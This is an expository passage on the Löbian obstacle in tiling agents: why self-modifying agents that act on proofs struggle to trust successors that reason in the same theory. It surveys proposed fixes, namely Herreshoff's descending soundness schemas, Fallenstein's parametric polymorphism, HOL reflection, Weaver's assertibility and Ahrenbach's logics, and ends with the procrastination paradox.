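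The loss can affect what an agent can do. Suppose the agent can install a machine that computes a Goodstein sequence from whatever number a customer enters, and installing it is acceptable only if the machine always finishes. The predecessor can prove that installing it is acceptable. The successor can prove that the machine will finish for any particular number, but it can't justify installing the machine before it knows which numbers customers will enter. A successor is meant to be more capable, so a design that makes each one a weaker reasoner than the last is unsatisfactory even if the chain is long enough for every practical purpose.

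### Three repairs that fail

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff considered several plausible repairs. One is to keep the theory unchanged and give the agents a criterion of action that refers to itself. For example, a criterion C might permit an action if the agent can prove that the action leads to ∅ ∨ G or to a successor that acts only under C. Diagonalisation makes such definitions legitimate.

The predecessor wants C to meet two conditions. C should permit b whenever there is an ordinary proof that b is acceptable, so T should prove □X(b) → C(b). C should also be trustworthy, so T should prove C(b) → X(b). Together these give □X(b) → X(b), and by Löb's theorem, T again proves that every action is acceptable. This argument applies to any criterion that T can express, including one that refers to itself. In the example, T can't prove that C is trustworthy. The predecessor can prove that its successor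 will take only actions that C permits, but this doesn't give it a proof that the result will be ∅ ∨ G.

Another repair is to define an endless sequence of theories. Let U₀ be Peano arithmetic together with the soundness schema for U₁, let U₁ be Peano arithmetic together with the soundness schema for U₂, and so on. An agent that uses U₀ builds one that uses U₁, which builds one that uses U₂. All the theories have the same form, so it seems that no agent has to use a weaker theory than its predecessor did.

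All of the theories Uₙ are inconsistent. To prove this, let σ be the sentence "at least one of the theories Uₙ is consistent", and assume Peano arithmetic plus σ. By σ, some Uₙ is consistent. This Uₙ contains the soundness schema for the next theory, so it proves that the next theory is consistent, and therefore proves σ. It also includes Peano arithmetic, so its consistency implies that Peano arithmetic plus σ is consistent. Peano arithmetic plus σ thus proves its own consistency, so it is inconsistent by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Peano arithmetic therefore disproves σ, and none of the theories Uₙ is consistent.

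Łełyk and Walsh record the general fact, which they credit to Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay. A computer can list an infinite sequence of sound theories, each of which proves that the next is consistent. But there is no computer-generated sequence of consistent theories for which Peano arithmetic can prove, in one general statement, that each theory proves the consistency of the next. Peano arithmetic can prove this statement about the sequence U₀, U₁, U₂, … directly from its definition, so the theories in that sequence cannot all be consistent.

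An agent also needs more than consistency, since a consistent theory can still prove false things about the effects of an action. But stronger kinds of trust leave less room for endless sequences. Call a theory 2-consistent if it remains consistent when we add any true sentence of the form "for every x there is a y such that …", where a computer could check the rest for given x and y. Pakhomov and Walsh proved that no computer can list an endless sequence of 2-consistent theories in which each proves the 2-consistency of the next, a theorem that Łełyk and Walsh later set out to generalise. This time the result holds whether or not Peano arithmetic can describe the sequence in one statement. Endless sequences are still possible if we accept theories that prove some falsehoods. Albert Visser constructed one in which every theory proves the whole soundness schema of the next, and one of the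 successful repairs for satisficers closely resembles it.

The remaining repair lets agents act on proofs about proofs. An agent that may take an action after proving A could also be allowed to take it after proving □A, □□A, or A preceded by any number of boxes. This seems harmless, because anyone who trusts T will consider each of these good evidence for A.

Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, shows why the rule isn't enough. The agent might prove the disjunction A ∨ □A without being able to prove A, □A, or any of the sentences with more boxes. The action is acceptable whether A is true or has a proof, but the rule doesn't let the agent act, because A ∨ □A is not on the list.

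A predecessor faces the same difficulty. It knows that its successor will have a proof with some number of boxes for each action, but it doesn't know how many, and the rule requires a definite number. A designer could set an upper limit for the successor. But the predecessor adds a box of its own when it reasons about the successor's proofs, so its limit has to be one higher, and the limit again drops with each successor.

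Ignoring the boxes altogether would be worse. Let Con be the sentence "Peano arithmetic is consistent". Peano arithmetic proves

□Con → □(0 = 1),

which is a form of Gödel's theorem. Weaver observes that if we remove the boxes, we get Con → 0 = 1, which says that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent.

### Four demands on a reasoning system

These failures suggest what a better system should allow, and Yudkowsky and Herreshoff framed the problem in those terms. Weaver describes four situations, mostly adapted from theirs, in which an agent intuitively should be able to act but can't.

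- Naturalistic trust: an agent builds an assistant that reasons in the same theory, and the assistant reports that it has proved A. The agent should be able to act on the report.
- Reflective trust: an agent proves that it could prove A, but the proof is too long to write out. It should be able to act without writing it out.
- Reflectively coherent quantified belief: an agent proves that, for every n, it can prove A(n). It should be able to act as if it had proved "for every n, A(n)".
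- Disjunctive trust: an agent proves A ∨ □A. It should be able to act as if it had proved A.

In the first case, an agent without the soundness schema has to fetch the assistant's proof and check it line by line, although it already knows every line will pass. Allowing agents to act on □A as well as A solves the first two cases but does not help with the other two.

The Goodstein sequences are an example of the third case, since Peano arithmetic proves that it can prove E(n) for every n but does not prove "for every n, E(n)". Yudkowsky and Herreshoff asked whether a theory could avoid this by proving "for every n, A(n)" whenever it proves "for every n, □A(n)". Weaver proved that no consistent theory can do this if it contains Peano arithmetic and a computer can list its axioms.

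In the proof, A(n) is the statement "n is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1". We can reason about any n inside the theory. If n is not the code of such a proof, a finite check will confirm this, so A(n) has a proof. If n is the code of such a proof, the theory is inconsistent and proves everything, including A(n). The theory therefore proves "for every n, □A(n)". If it also proved "for every n, A(n)", it would prove its own consistency.

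An agent can therefore meet the third demand only through its rules for acting, not through a theory that proves the general statement. Weaver thought it reasonable for a proof of "for every n, □A(n)" to permit the same actions as a proof of the statement itself, and looked for a principled rule that would allow this.

Delegating action is harder than any of the four cases. In each case, the agent has a particular sentence in mind and needs permission for a particular action. An agent that lets a successor act for itself must endorse every judgement the successor might make, including those about situations neither has encountered. Weaver notes that a designer could avoid this harder problem by letting the successor prove theorems but not act. The first agent would then always have a definite report to consider. For an agent that rewrites itself, this might mean that it cannot change some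 parts of its code.

### Three principles that conflict

The obstacle arises from a combination of three requirements, and an agent that gives up any one of them can avoid it.

Without the Vingean principle, the predecessor could work out each of the successor's actions and check the proof behind it, so it would not need the soundness schema. If the design did not have to tile, each agent could use a weaker theory than its predecessor's, as in the sequence of theories that descends to Peano arithmetic.

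The third requirement, the naturalistic principle, is that an agent apply a single criterion to all its actions, including changes to itself. An agent that drops this requirement can use the split criterion, which has a separate rule for self-modification.

The split criterion removes the obstacle only for what counts as the agent itself. Suppose another laboratory has built a machine that reasons in the same theory, and the agent is deciding whether to switch it on. Switching it on is an action in the outside world, so the agent must prove that the result will be acceptable, which requires trusting the machine's proofs. The same machine would pass if it were installed as an upgrade. The agent would therefore have reason to treat identical programs differently depending on whether they run as part of it or separately, which is strange if all that matters is what they will do.

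### Whether the obstacle matters in practice

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff did not expect the difficulty to prevent anyone from building AI. An engineer can always build a system that changes itself without proving that the changes are safe. Even for a system that is supposed to check its changes, it is not obvious that the difficulty would ever cause a problem.

A designer could permanently fix the system's top level, which might contain the goal, the verifier and the general method of learning, and let everything beneath it change. Before the system replaces a slow sorting routine with a faster one, the verifier can require a proof that both return the same list. That proof is about sorting, so it doesn't require the system to trust its own theory. The system can also choose changes that are easy to check. Program verification often groups a program's possible states into finitely many classes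 and checks every transition between them, and engineers have used such methods successfully on complicated software. If the rest of the system can still become as capable as anyone needs, it may not matter that the top level can't approve its own replacement.

A system that modifies itself many times needs far more confidence in each change than one that does so once. Suppose a system makes a billion changes to itself, and each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of damaging its goal. About a thousand of them will do damage. To have a 99 per cent chance of avoiding all damage, the system would need an error rate of about one in a hundred billion per change. Careful informal reasoning is unlikely to be that reliable, and formal proof is the best-known method that might be.

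The original designers also cannot verify the millionth version by examining its code, because the version before it will have designed it using ideas that nobody yet has. The argument for its safety has to be that each version builds only safe successors, because its own predecessor built only safe successors. This argument depends on what later versions will prove, so it requires the general trust that Löb's theorem rules out. The designers use that trust themselves when they say that a system which changes only after finding a proof of safety will remain safe, and it would be odd if the system could not follow their reasoning.

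This reply is convincing for systems that redesign themselves completely. It is much weaker for systems with a fixed top level, since a system that never replaces its verifier doesn't have to decide whether to trust a new one. Whether the top level can stay fixed depends on what else the system can do, because a system that can act in the world may be able to build a separate agent with a different top level.

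Demski and colleagues note that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. So needing very high confidence does not mean an agent must get it from proofs in a single theory.

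## Proof systems that let satisficers build successors without end

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper describes two ways for satisficers to form an endless line in which each agent proves that the next is safe to build. Herreshoff devised one and Fallenstein the other. Both keep the satisficer's five-line proof but replace its second line, the soundness of the successor's proofs, with something that Löb's theorem allows. Weaver notes that both constructions keep every agent's deductive power at or above a level fixed at the start. Each has a drawback. Herreshoff's agents believe a false mathematical statement, and Fallenstein's can prove their successors safe only for a limited stretch of the future.

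### Descending soundness schemas

The theories U₀, U₁, U₂, … were inconsistent because Peano arithmetic could prove the general statement that each theory proves the next one consistent. To avoid this, Herreshoff attached a condition to each step that Peano arithmetic can prove for any particular number but can't prove for all numbers at once.

The condition, ψ(n), is the sentence "n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF". Let Dₙ be Peano arithmetic together with the axiom

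ψ(n) → (□ₙ₊₁φ → φ)

for every φ, where □ₙ₊₁φ means "Dₙ₊₁ proves φ". The axioms include the quantified form that the satisficer's proof uses. As with the theories Uₙ, the axioms of each theory refer to the next theory, and diagonalisation makes this legitimate.

Suppose an agent uses D₇. A short calculation shows that 7 does not encode a proof of a contradiction, so D₇ proves ψ(7). The axioms then yield the soundness schema for D₈, and one instance of that schema is the second line of the proof for a successor that uses D₈. That successor can check the number 8 in the same way and build an agent that uses D₉. If ZF is consistent, as almost all mathematicians believe, the check succeeds for every number, so the sequence of successors can continue forever.

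To show that the theories Dₙ are consistent, first suppose that ZF is inconsistent. Then for every n there is some m ≥ n for which ψ(m) is false, because adding idle lines to one proof of a contradiction gives infinitely many others. Suppose Dₙ proves a false sentence of arithmetic. The first false line of the proof can't be an axiom of Peano arithmetic or follow by logic from the earlier lines, which are all true, so it must be one of the added axioms. But ψ(n) → (□ₙ₊₁φ → φ) is false only if Dₙ₊₁ proves φ and φ is false, so Dₙ₊₁ also proves a false sentence. Repeating this argument shows that Dₘ proves a false sentence too. But the added axioms of Dₘ are all true because ψ(m) is false, so Dₘ proves no false sentence, and therefore neither does Dₙ.

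ZF can carry out this whole argument, so it proves that if ZF is inconsistent, every Dₙ proves only truths. If some Dₙ proved a contradiction, ZF could verify that proof line by line and therefore prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, ZF can do this only if it is inconsistent. So if ZF is consistent, every Dₙ is consistent.

Every agent in this line can prove that all Goodstein sequences reach 0, the theorem that an agent lost when it moved from T₁ to T₀. Dₙ has the soundness schema for Dₙ₊₁, which contains Peano arithmetic, so Dₙ also has the schema for Peano arithmetic. Each theory keeps all the theorems of Peano arithmetic but is still weaker than the one before, because Dₙ proves everything that Dₙ₊₁ proves and also proves that Dₙ₊₁ is consistent.

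The drawback is that every Dₙ proves that ZF is inconsistent. Let A be the sentence "for every k, ψ(k)", which amounts to the consistency of ZF, and add A to each theory.

1. Dₙ + A proves □ₙ₊₁φ → φ for every φ, because A implies ψ(n).
2. If Dₙ₊₁ + A were inconsistent, Dₙ₊₁ would prove that A is false, and by line 1 A would be false.
3. Since Dₙ + A includes A, it proves that Dₙ₊₁ + A is consistent.
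4. Peano arithmetic can prove line 3 for all n in one statement. The argument that ruled out the theories Uₙ therefore applies here, and every Dₙ + A is inconsistent.
5. So Dₙ proves that A is false.

D₀ thus proves each of the individual cases ψ(0), ψ(1), ψ(2) and so on, but it also proves that some case fails. So Pakhomov and Walsh's theorem about endless sequences of 2-consistent theories does not apply to this sequence, because a 2-consistent theory would remain consistent if we added the true sentence A.

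The false theorem can mislead an agent. Suppose an agent that uses D₀ can switch on a machine that searches for a contradiction in ZF and rings a bell if it finds one. The agent can prove that the bell will ring, so if its goal is to have the bell ring, it may switch on the machine and do nothing else. Goals of avoiding something are safer. If a computation produces a certain result, Peano arithmetic can prove that it does, so a consistent theory that contains Peano arithmetic can't prove that it never does.

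### Parametric polymorphism

In Fallenstein's construction, all the agents use a single theory. The name comes from programming, where a polymorphic function works for inputs of any type. Here a proof has to work for any value of an unknown whole number, κ. Let P be Peano arithmetic with the extra constant κ and, for every φ, the axiom

κ > 0 → (□φ(κ) → φ(κ − 1)),

where □ now means provability in P itself. If P proves something about κ, an agent can conclude that it holds for κ − 1, unless κ is already 0.

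P is sound whichever whole number κ stands for, and the proof is by induction on κ. If κ is 0, the added axioms are true because they apply only when κ > 0. Suppose that everything P proves is true when κ is k, and let κ be k + 1. An added axiom is then true as long as φ(k) is true whenever P proves φ(κ), which we have just supposed. All the axioms are therefore true when κ is k + 1, and so is everything that follows from them.

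Löb's theorem doesn't apply, because it requires P to prove □φ → φ, with the same sentence on both sides. For a sentence φ that doesn't mention κ, P proves only □φ → (κ > 0 → φ). If we start with the longer sentence "κ > 0 → φ" instead, P proves only that its provability implies "κ > 1 → φ", and each further attempt falls short by one in the same way. Adding the axiom κ > 0 to P would give □φ → φ, but it would also make the theory inconsistent, because the theory would then prove its own consistency.

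The agents' criterion has to mention κ as well. Let S(t, u) mean that nothing worse than the null outcome happens at any step from t to u. An agent that acts at step t may take action b if P proves

do(b) → S(t, t + κ).

Suppose that the predecessor acts at step t and the successor at step t + 1. The predecessor can reason as follows.

1. By design, the successor takes b only if P proves do(b) → S(t + 1, t + 1 + κ).
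2. By the axioms of P, if κ > 0, then do(b) → S(t + 1, t + 1 + (κ − 1)), which is the same as do(b) → S(t + 1, t + κ).
3. So if κ > 0 and the successor acts, S(t + 1, t + κ) is true. It is also true if the successor does nothing, because inaction is harmless.
4. Building the successor does no harm at step t, so S(t, t) is true.
5. If κ > 0, lines 3 and 4 give S(t, t + κ). If κ = 0, line 4 is enough.

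For example, let t be 5 and κ be 10. The successor acts at step 6 and has a proof that covers steps 6 to 16. The predecessor can rely on that proof only for steps 6 to 15, but its own criterion requires safety only from step 5 to step 15. Trusting the proof loses one step, but the successor's proof extends one step further because the successor acts one step later. The successor can therefore build another agent in the same way.

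A designer who accepts the soundness of P can conclude that the agents will never cause harm, since the proof behind each action holds for every value of κ. The agents can't draw this conclusion themselves, because they can prove that they are safe for κ steps but not that "for every k, they are safe for k steps".

The theory is also weaker than it looks. If we replace κ with 0 throughout a proof in P, every added axiom becomes trivially true, so any theorem that doesn't mention κ is already a theorem of Peano arithmetic. For example, P proves only that if κ > 0, then all Goodstein sequences reach 0. Fallenstein's agents avoid the false theorem in Herreshoff's strong theory, but their own true theory leaves its stronger claims conditional.

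Goals that require achieving something are harder to pass on. Suppose the agents must press a button within κ steps. If κ is 0, an agent that leaves the button to its successor has already missed the deadline. P is sound for κ = 0, so it can't prove that this agent will succeed. The agent therefore has to press the button itself, which at least prevents a line of agents from putting the task off forever.

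### What the two constructions accept

Neither construction gives agents unconditional trust in their own theory. The table applies Weaver's four demands to an agent that uses Dₙ and to one that uses P. For P, the sentence A is a claim that an action is safe for κ steps.

| Demand | Descending schemas | Parametric polymorphism |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalistic trust: act on an assistant's report of A | Met if the assistant uses Dₙ₊₁, but not if it uses Dₙ | The assistant can use P, but the agent can rely on one step fewer |
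| Reflective trust: act on a proof that A is provable | Met for provability in Dₙ₊₁ only | Met with the loss of one step |
| Quantified belief: go from "every A(n) is provable" to "every A(n) is true" | Met for provability in Dₙ₊₁ only | Met with the loss of one step |
| Disjunctive trust: act on "A is true or provable" | Met for provability in Dₙ₊₁ only | Met with the loss of one step |

The entries for P also depend on κ > 0. An agent can make up the missing step by asking its assistant for a proof that covers κ + 1 steps and then checking the present step itself. No similar remedy lets Dₙ meet the demand for quantified belief with its own proofs, because Weaver's theorem rules this out for every consistent theory of this kind.

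Both constructions produce agents that tile, within the idealised setting of the satisficer's proof. The tiling is cleaner for P because every agent has the same theory and the same criterion, apart from the current time. Herreshoff's theories share a pattern, but each agent has different axioms from its predecessor.

### Reflection in a working proof assistant

In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) implemented a version of parametric polymorphism in HOL4, a program that checks proofs in higher-order logic (HOL). HOL allows quantification over functions and sets as well as individual objects. They worked with two copies of the logic: inner HOL, which they treated as a mathematical object, and outer HOL, in which they proved things about inner HOL.

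Fallenstein and Kumar first wanted outer HOL to prove statements of the form "if inner HOL proves φ, then φ". Earlier work on HOL, which Kumar took part in, had shown that whatever inner HOL proves is true in every model of inner HOL. They added a program that builds a model to match the objects of outer HOL. Given a sentence φ, the program produces a proof that φ's inner copy is true in this model exactly when φ itself is true. A proof of the inner copy then implies φ. The program has about 1,800 lines of code, supported by about 1,000 lines of proof script.

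Such a model has to be very large, so Fallenstein and Kumar assumed that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists. This is an infinite size too large to reach from below by forming sets of subsets or by combining fewer than that many smaller sets. Inner HOL lacks this assumption, so outer HOL is stronger, and this kind of trust covers only one handover.

They then considered an operating system that can replace itself with an updated version but must never do something unsafe, such as overwriting a particular file. If every update must keep the replacement mechanism unchanged, the designers need to show just once that valid proofs have true conclusions. Repeated trust is necessary when an update may also change the mechanism.

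Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, and any later versions it permits, behave safely for t updates. Let LCA(t) mean, roughly, that there are t strongly inaccessible cardinals, each larger than the last. The system installs v only if it has a proof in inner HOL that

for every t, LCA(t) → Safe(t, v).

Fallenstein and Kumar's program can prove in outer HOL that whenever such a proof exists,

for every t, LCA(t + 1) → Safe(t, v).

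This needs one more cardinal than the installed proof, but the first version, v₀, also has to cover one more update than v does. If LCA(t + 1) holds, every v that v₀ can install is safe for t updates. If v₀ also behaves safely until it installs v, it is safe for t + 1 updates. So LCA(t + 1) → Safe(t + 1, v₀), which has the same form as the proof that v₀ requires of its updates. Here t plays the role that κ played before.

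The designers have to assume LCA(t) for every t to conclude that the system is safe for any number of updates. That assumption holds if a Mahlo cardinal exists, which is an even stronger assumption but not an unusual one in set theory.

The implementation exposed a problem that wasn't obvious on paper. HOL has type variables, which stand for any type of object. The model of inner HOL is built in such a type, μ, and can't contain a copy of μ. If the sentence being considered mentions μ, the program generates the impossible assumption that μ is smaller than itself. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes HOL's polymorphism as the source of the most important difficulties and names toy models of agents within HOL as the project's next goal.

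Fallenstein and Kumar produced machine-checked versions of the step that a self-modifying program would need, but they did not build the operating system or any other such program. They compared their work with Milawa, an existing proof checker that users can replace if they prove that the new version accepts only what the old one could already prove. In a similar extension of HOL, users would instead prove that everything the new checker accepts is true, so they could install one that accepts more than the old one.

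### Programs that must accept chocolate

A toy model can be used to compare rules for accepting successors without set theory. *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, a forum post by cousin_it, describes a program X that faces one of two questions. Either someone offers it chocolate, or someone shows it the source code of another program, Y, and asks whether it accepts Y as its successor. X is a winner if it says yes to chocolate and so does every program it accepts, every program those accept, and so on. Otherwise it is a loser. X can consult an oracle that knows which sentences Peano arithmetic proves, so it never runs out of time to search for a proof.

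All the candidate programs say yes to chocolate and differ only in which successors they accept. A program that accepts no successor wins, but is useless. One that accepts only exact copies of itself also wins, but rejects a copy with a trivial change to the code. A program that accepts any successor that Peano arithmetic proves to be a winner is more flexible, but it can't accept itself, because of the Löbian obstacle.

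Suppose X accepts Y if Peano arithmetic proves φ, where φ is the sentence "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner". X then accepts itself, since φ is trivial when Y is X, but it also accepts every other program. If φ has a proof, then X accepts Y, so if X is a winner, Y must be one too, which is φ. This argument can be formalized in Peano arithmetic, which therefore proves □φ → φ and, by Löb's theorem, proves φ for every Y. X is therefore a loser, because it accepts even programs that refuse chocolate.

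Counting the steps to a loss solves the problem. A program loses in one step if it refuses chocolate, in two steps if it accepts a program that refuses, and so on. X now accepts Y if Peano arithmetic proves that, for every n, if X can't lose in n steps, Y can't either. X says yes to chocolate, so it can't lose in one step. If the proofs are sound, no successor it accepts can lose in one step, so X can't lose in two. Its successors then can't lose in two steps, so X can't lose in three, and by induction X never loses.

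X still accepts itself and every program that Peano arithmetic proves to be a winner. The argument from Löb's theorem no longer works, because of the same shortfall that protects P. If X accepts Y and can't lose in n + 1 steps, it follows only that Y can't lose in n steps, which is one step short of what the rule requires.

The discussion credits a correspondent named Wei with another rule, which does not count steps. X accepts Y if Peano arithmetic proves that Y says yes to chocolate and accepts only programs that X accepts. This rule also lets X accept itself, but cousin_it found a program that the step-counting rule accepts and Wei's rule rejects.

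*Working through a small tiling result*, a follow-up from 2025, changes the standard successors must meet. A program is good if it says yes to chocolate and, for every successor it accepts, Peano arithmetic proves that the successor is good. This definition refers to itself only inside a claim about proofs, so diagonalisation makes it legitimate. Suppose X says yes to chocolate and accepts exactly those programs that Peano arithmetic proves to be good. Then X is good, because it accepts a successor only when the required proof exists. Peano arithmetic can prove this from X's code, so X accepts itself. If Peano arithmetic is sound, every program in the line of successors will say yes to chocolate.

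This is the split criterion again, with chocolate as the external action and accepting a successor as the internal one. The two kinds of action are easy to tell apart here because the two questions always arrive separately. The 2025 post calls its own fix brittle and notes that X wrongly rejects a program that accepts successors when it can prove that a proof of their goodness exists.

The step-counting program and the one from 2025 both tile, but only in a setting where the effects of every answer are known.

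### Weaver's notion of assertibility

Weaver introduced assertibility, a notion weaker than truth, to let agents act on proofs about proofs. A sentence is assertible if there is a perfect rational justification for asserting it, which need not be a proof in any particular formal system. J(A) means "A is assertible". An agent can always infer J(A) from A, but no axiom lets it infer A from J(A). J also distributes over "and", "or" and "for every". For example, J(A or B) holds exactly when J(A) or J(B) does.

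Weaver's reason for omitting the axiom that everything assertible is true was the risk of circularity, since the axiom would endorse all justifications, including those that use it. A sentence L equivalent to "L is not assertible" shows the danger. If L were true, L would not be assertible, but J(L), meaning that L is assertible, would also follow from L. So L is false. If J(L) implied L, then L would not be assertible, which would make L true as well as false. Without the axiom, the argument shows only that L is false. Weaver also had to give up the law that every sentence involving J is either true or false, since it would lead to J(0 = 1).

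He added these rules to a base theory such as Peano arithmetic, together with an axiom that all the other axioms are assertible. The resulting system proves a single statement about itself:

for every A, if this system proves A, then J(A).

The proof goes through a derivation line by line. The axioms are assertible, and any line that follows by logic from assertible lines is assertible too. If the base theory is sound, the system also proves no false sentence A of arithmetic, nor J(A), J(J(A)) or any longer version. Consistency of the base theory isn't enough, because the system proves J(0 = 1) if the base is Peano arithmetic plus the false axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent.

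The agents follow what Weaver called the box rule, under which J(A) permits any action that A permits. This meets all four of his demands. A proof that A is provable gives J(A), which satisfies the demands for naturalistic and reflective trust. The agent can also go from "for every n, A(n) is provable" to "for every n, J(A(n))" and then to J("for every n, A(n)"). It can go from "A is true or provable" to "J(A) or J(A)", and hence to J(A). But the rule doesn't let an agent ignore provability altogether. The agent can't derive J(Con → 0 = 1) from □Con → □(0 = 1), because J(A) → J(B) doesn't imply J(A → B).

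For delegation, which is harder, Weaver added constants κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, … with the axioms κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, κ₂ = κ₃ + 1, and so on. The first agent may take action b if it proves

do(b) → Jᵏ(G), with k = κ₁,

where Jᵏ(G) stands for G with k copies of J in front of it. The second agent's criterion has κ₂ copies. If the first agent knows that its successor will take some action b, it also knows that do(b) → Jᵏ(G), with k = κ₂, has a proof. That conditional is therefore assertible, and so is do(b), because it is true. Together they give J(Jᵏ(G)). This has κ₂ + 1 copies of J, which is κ₁, so the first agent may build the second.

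No ordinary whole numbers satisfy all of these axioms, because the sequence κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, … would have to decrease forever. The axioms are still consistent, since any proof uses only finitely many of them. Weaver thought that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's constructions had a similarly "nonstandard flavor" and that this was probably unavoidable for the problem as they posed it.

Weaver's design yields an endless line of agents with the same theory, but he assumed without proof that his two main theorems still hold with the constants added. The first agent must also know that its successor will act, unless the designers count a failed search as an acceptable outcome. No agent in the line proves G. Each relies instead on a rule that lets it act on J(G), and only someone who already believes that the base theory is sound can justify that rule.

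### Logics without positive introspection

Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, looked for a condition in the proof of Löb's theorem that an agent could do without. In epistemic logic, Kφ means "the agent knows φ". The condition that T proves □φ → □□φ corresponds to Kφ → KKφ, or positive introspection, which means that an agent that knows something knows that it knows it. The standard logics of knowledge, S4 and S5, include positive introspection and also Kφ → φ, which holds because nobody can know a falsehood. Ahrenbach pointed out that if an agent can also form self-referential sentences, Löb's theorem applies and the agent knows every sentence.

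Ahrenbach's two alternative logics keep Kφ → φ but drop positive introspection for both knowledge and belief, and add a weaker link between the two. An agent believes φ only if its knowing φ is compatible with its beliefs in one logic, or with what it knows in the other. Neither logic can derive Löb's theorem for belief, and he gave a counterexample.

For knowledge, dropping positive introspection isn't enough to prevent a contradiction. Let φ be equivalent to "the agent does not know φ". If the agent knew φ, φ would be true, so the agent would not know it. The logic therefore proves that the agent does not know φ, and so it proves φ. But Ahrenbach's logics keep the rule that an agent knows every theorem, so the agent knows φ, a contradiction. Weaver avoided almost the same argument by not letting J(A) imply A.

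Ahrenbach's logics are consistent as he wrote them, because their axioms don't supply this self-referential sentence. But he intended them for agents that can form such sentences, and his proof that they are safe covers only the belief operator. Belief doesn't lead to the contradiction, because an agent can believe something false.

Even a successful logic of this kind would not be enough to build a tiling agent. Ahrenbach's logics describe what an agent knows and believes, but not its actions, its successors or a criterion for building them. A designer also can't drop the corresponding principle for formal proof, because Peano arithmetic proves □φ → □□φ for every φ. An agent that bases its trust on proofs in Peano arithmetic still faces the Löbian obstacle, whatever logic describes its knowledge.

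## What a satisficer's approval of its successor leaves open

A valid tiling proof shows that a satisficer may build a successor of a certain design, but not that any agent in the line will ever reach the goal or that the later agents will still be satisficers. A designer has to check for such failures separately.

### The button that nobody presses

In the procrastination paradox, an agent's goal is that someone should press a certain button, no matter when. The agent can press it now or leave it to its successor, which will face the same choice a moment later. As Fallenstein and Soares describe it, the agent might reason that if it leaves the button alone, its successor will either press it or have a proof that someone will press it later. Someone presses the button either way, so the agent concludes that there is no harm in leaving it. But every later agent can reason in the same way,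 and if they all do, nobody ever presses the button.

Fallenstein and Soares formalise the argument with a single theory T that proves its own soundness schema. Pressing the button is worth 1, leaving it unpressed is worth whatever the same agent will get at the next step, and the fallback action is to press. T then proves that leaving the button unpressed is at least as good as pressing it. T is inconsistent by Gödel's theorem and therefore proves everything, but the same result also holds with Herreshoff's descending soundness schemas, which are consistent if ZF is.

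Number the agents 0, 1, 2, … and let agent n use the theory Dₙ, which proves the soundness schema for Dₙ₊₁. Let Gₙ be the sentence "agent n or some later agent presses the button". Agent n leaves the button if Dₙ proves Gₙ₊₁, and otherwise presses it. (To keep the example simple, suppose the agents can consult an oracle that knows what each theory proves.) Dₙ proves each of these lines:

1. From the successor's program: agent n + 1 presses the button, or □ₙ₊₁Gₙ₊₂
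2. From the soundness of Dₙ₊₁: □ₙ₊₁Gₙ₊₂ → Gₙ₊₂
3. From lines 1 and 2: agent n + 1 or some later agent presses the button, which is Gₙ₊₁

So agent n doesn't press the button. Since n was arbitrary, every agent proves that a later one will press it, but none does. The agents have proved something false without ever reaching a contradiction, like the agent that expected its machine to find a contradiction in ZF and ring the bell.

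In *The Procrastination Paradox*, Yudkowsky (2013) reports a general theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong. If every theory in an infinite sequence extends Peano arithmetic and proves the soundness of the next, all the theories have only nonstandard models. A nonstandard model satisfies the axioms but contains extra "numbers" that come after all of 0, 1, 2 and so on. In such a model, G₀ can be true because an agent at one of the extra numbers presses the button, even though the real sequence of agents never reaches that agent.

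### Forms of trust that exclude the paradox

If all the agents use plain Peano arithmetic, the first one presses the button because it can't prove that a later agent will. An agent in this example presses only when it has no such proof, so a proof that some later agent will press would show that there is something Peano arithmetic doesn't prove. This would imply that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which it can't prove about itself. Fallenstein and Soares make the same point about ZFC (ZF with the axiom of choice). They describe the Löbian obstacle as the way ZFC solves the procrastination paradox, and warn that a solution to the obstacle must not reintroduce the paradox.

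The hierarchy of theories that descends to Peano arithmetic also ensures that the button gets pressed. An agent that uses T₅ can leave the pressing to one that uses T₄, and so on, but the agent that uses T₀ has no grounds for leaving it to a successor, so it presses the button itself. Starting from a higher ordinal lets the agents delay longer, but not forever. Parametric polymorphism rules out the paradox by giving the agents a deadline of κ steps, where κ might be 0.

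A commenter on LessWrong asked of one tiling proposal when a proof that an action achieves the goal guarantees that the agent really achieves it. Fallenstein (2013), in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, gives an answer for one class of goals. Let Cₙ be Peano arithmetic with the single extra axiom

ψ(n) → "Cₙ₊₁ is consistent",

where ψ(n) is Herreshoff's condition, now stated for ZFC. This is a weaker axiom than Herreshoff's, since it asserts only consistency. If ZFC is consistent, then so is every Cₙ, by a variation on the earlier proof. The extra axiom is therefore true for every n, and the theories prove only truths.

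Consistency is enough for an agent to trust its successor's proofs of some sentences, namely those of the form "for every x, …" where a computer can check each case. As with Herreshoff's theories, a consistent theory that contains Peano arithmetic can't prove such a sentence if it is false. Cₙ proves that Cₙ₊₁ is consistent, so it can accept any such sentence that its successor proves. Fallenstein's example of a suitable goal is "do not destroy the world", provided that a computer could check, for any given time, whether the world is still there.

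The statement "someone presses the button" has a different form. No finite observation can refute it, because the button could still be pressed later, so Cₙ does not in general allow an agent to trust a successor's proof of the statement. An agent might still prove by other means that a later agent will press the button, and because the theories are sound, that conclusion would be true.

Discounting can put goals of achievement into the form that these theories can handle. In Fallenstein and Soares's setup, an agent receives a utility between 0 and 1 at each step t, which is multiplied by a discount factor γₜ, and the discount factors have a finite sum. The steps after any step N can therefore add at most the sum of their discount factors. The claim that a plan is at least as good as the fallback is then equivalent to the following claim.

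For every N and M: (plan's discounted utility up to N) + (sum of γₜ after N) ≥ (fallback's discounted utility up to M)

If all the quantities are computable rational numbers, a computer can check each case. An agent that uses one of the sound theories can therefore accept this claim from its successor.

In the button example, let the factors be 1, ½, ¼ and so on, and let pressing yield a utility of 1 at the step when it happens. The fallback, pressing at once, is worth 1. If nobody has pressed by the second step, the remaining factors add up to only ½, so the inequality fails. No sound theory can prove that leaving the button is as good as pressing it, so the agent presses.

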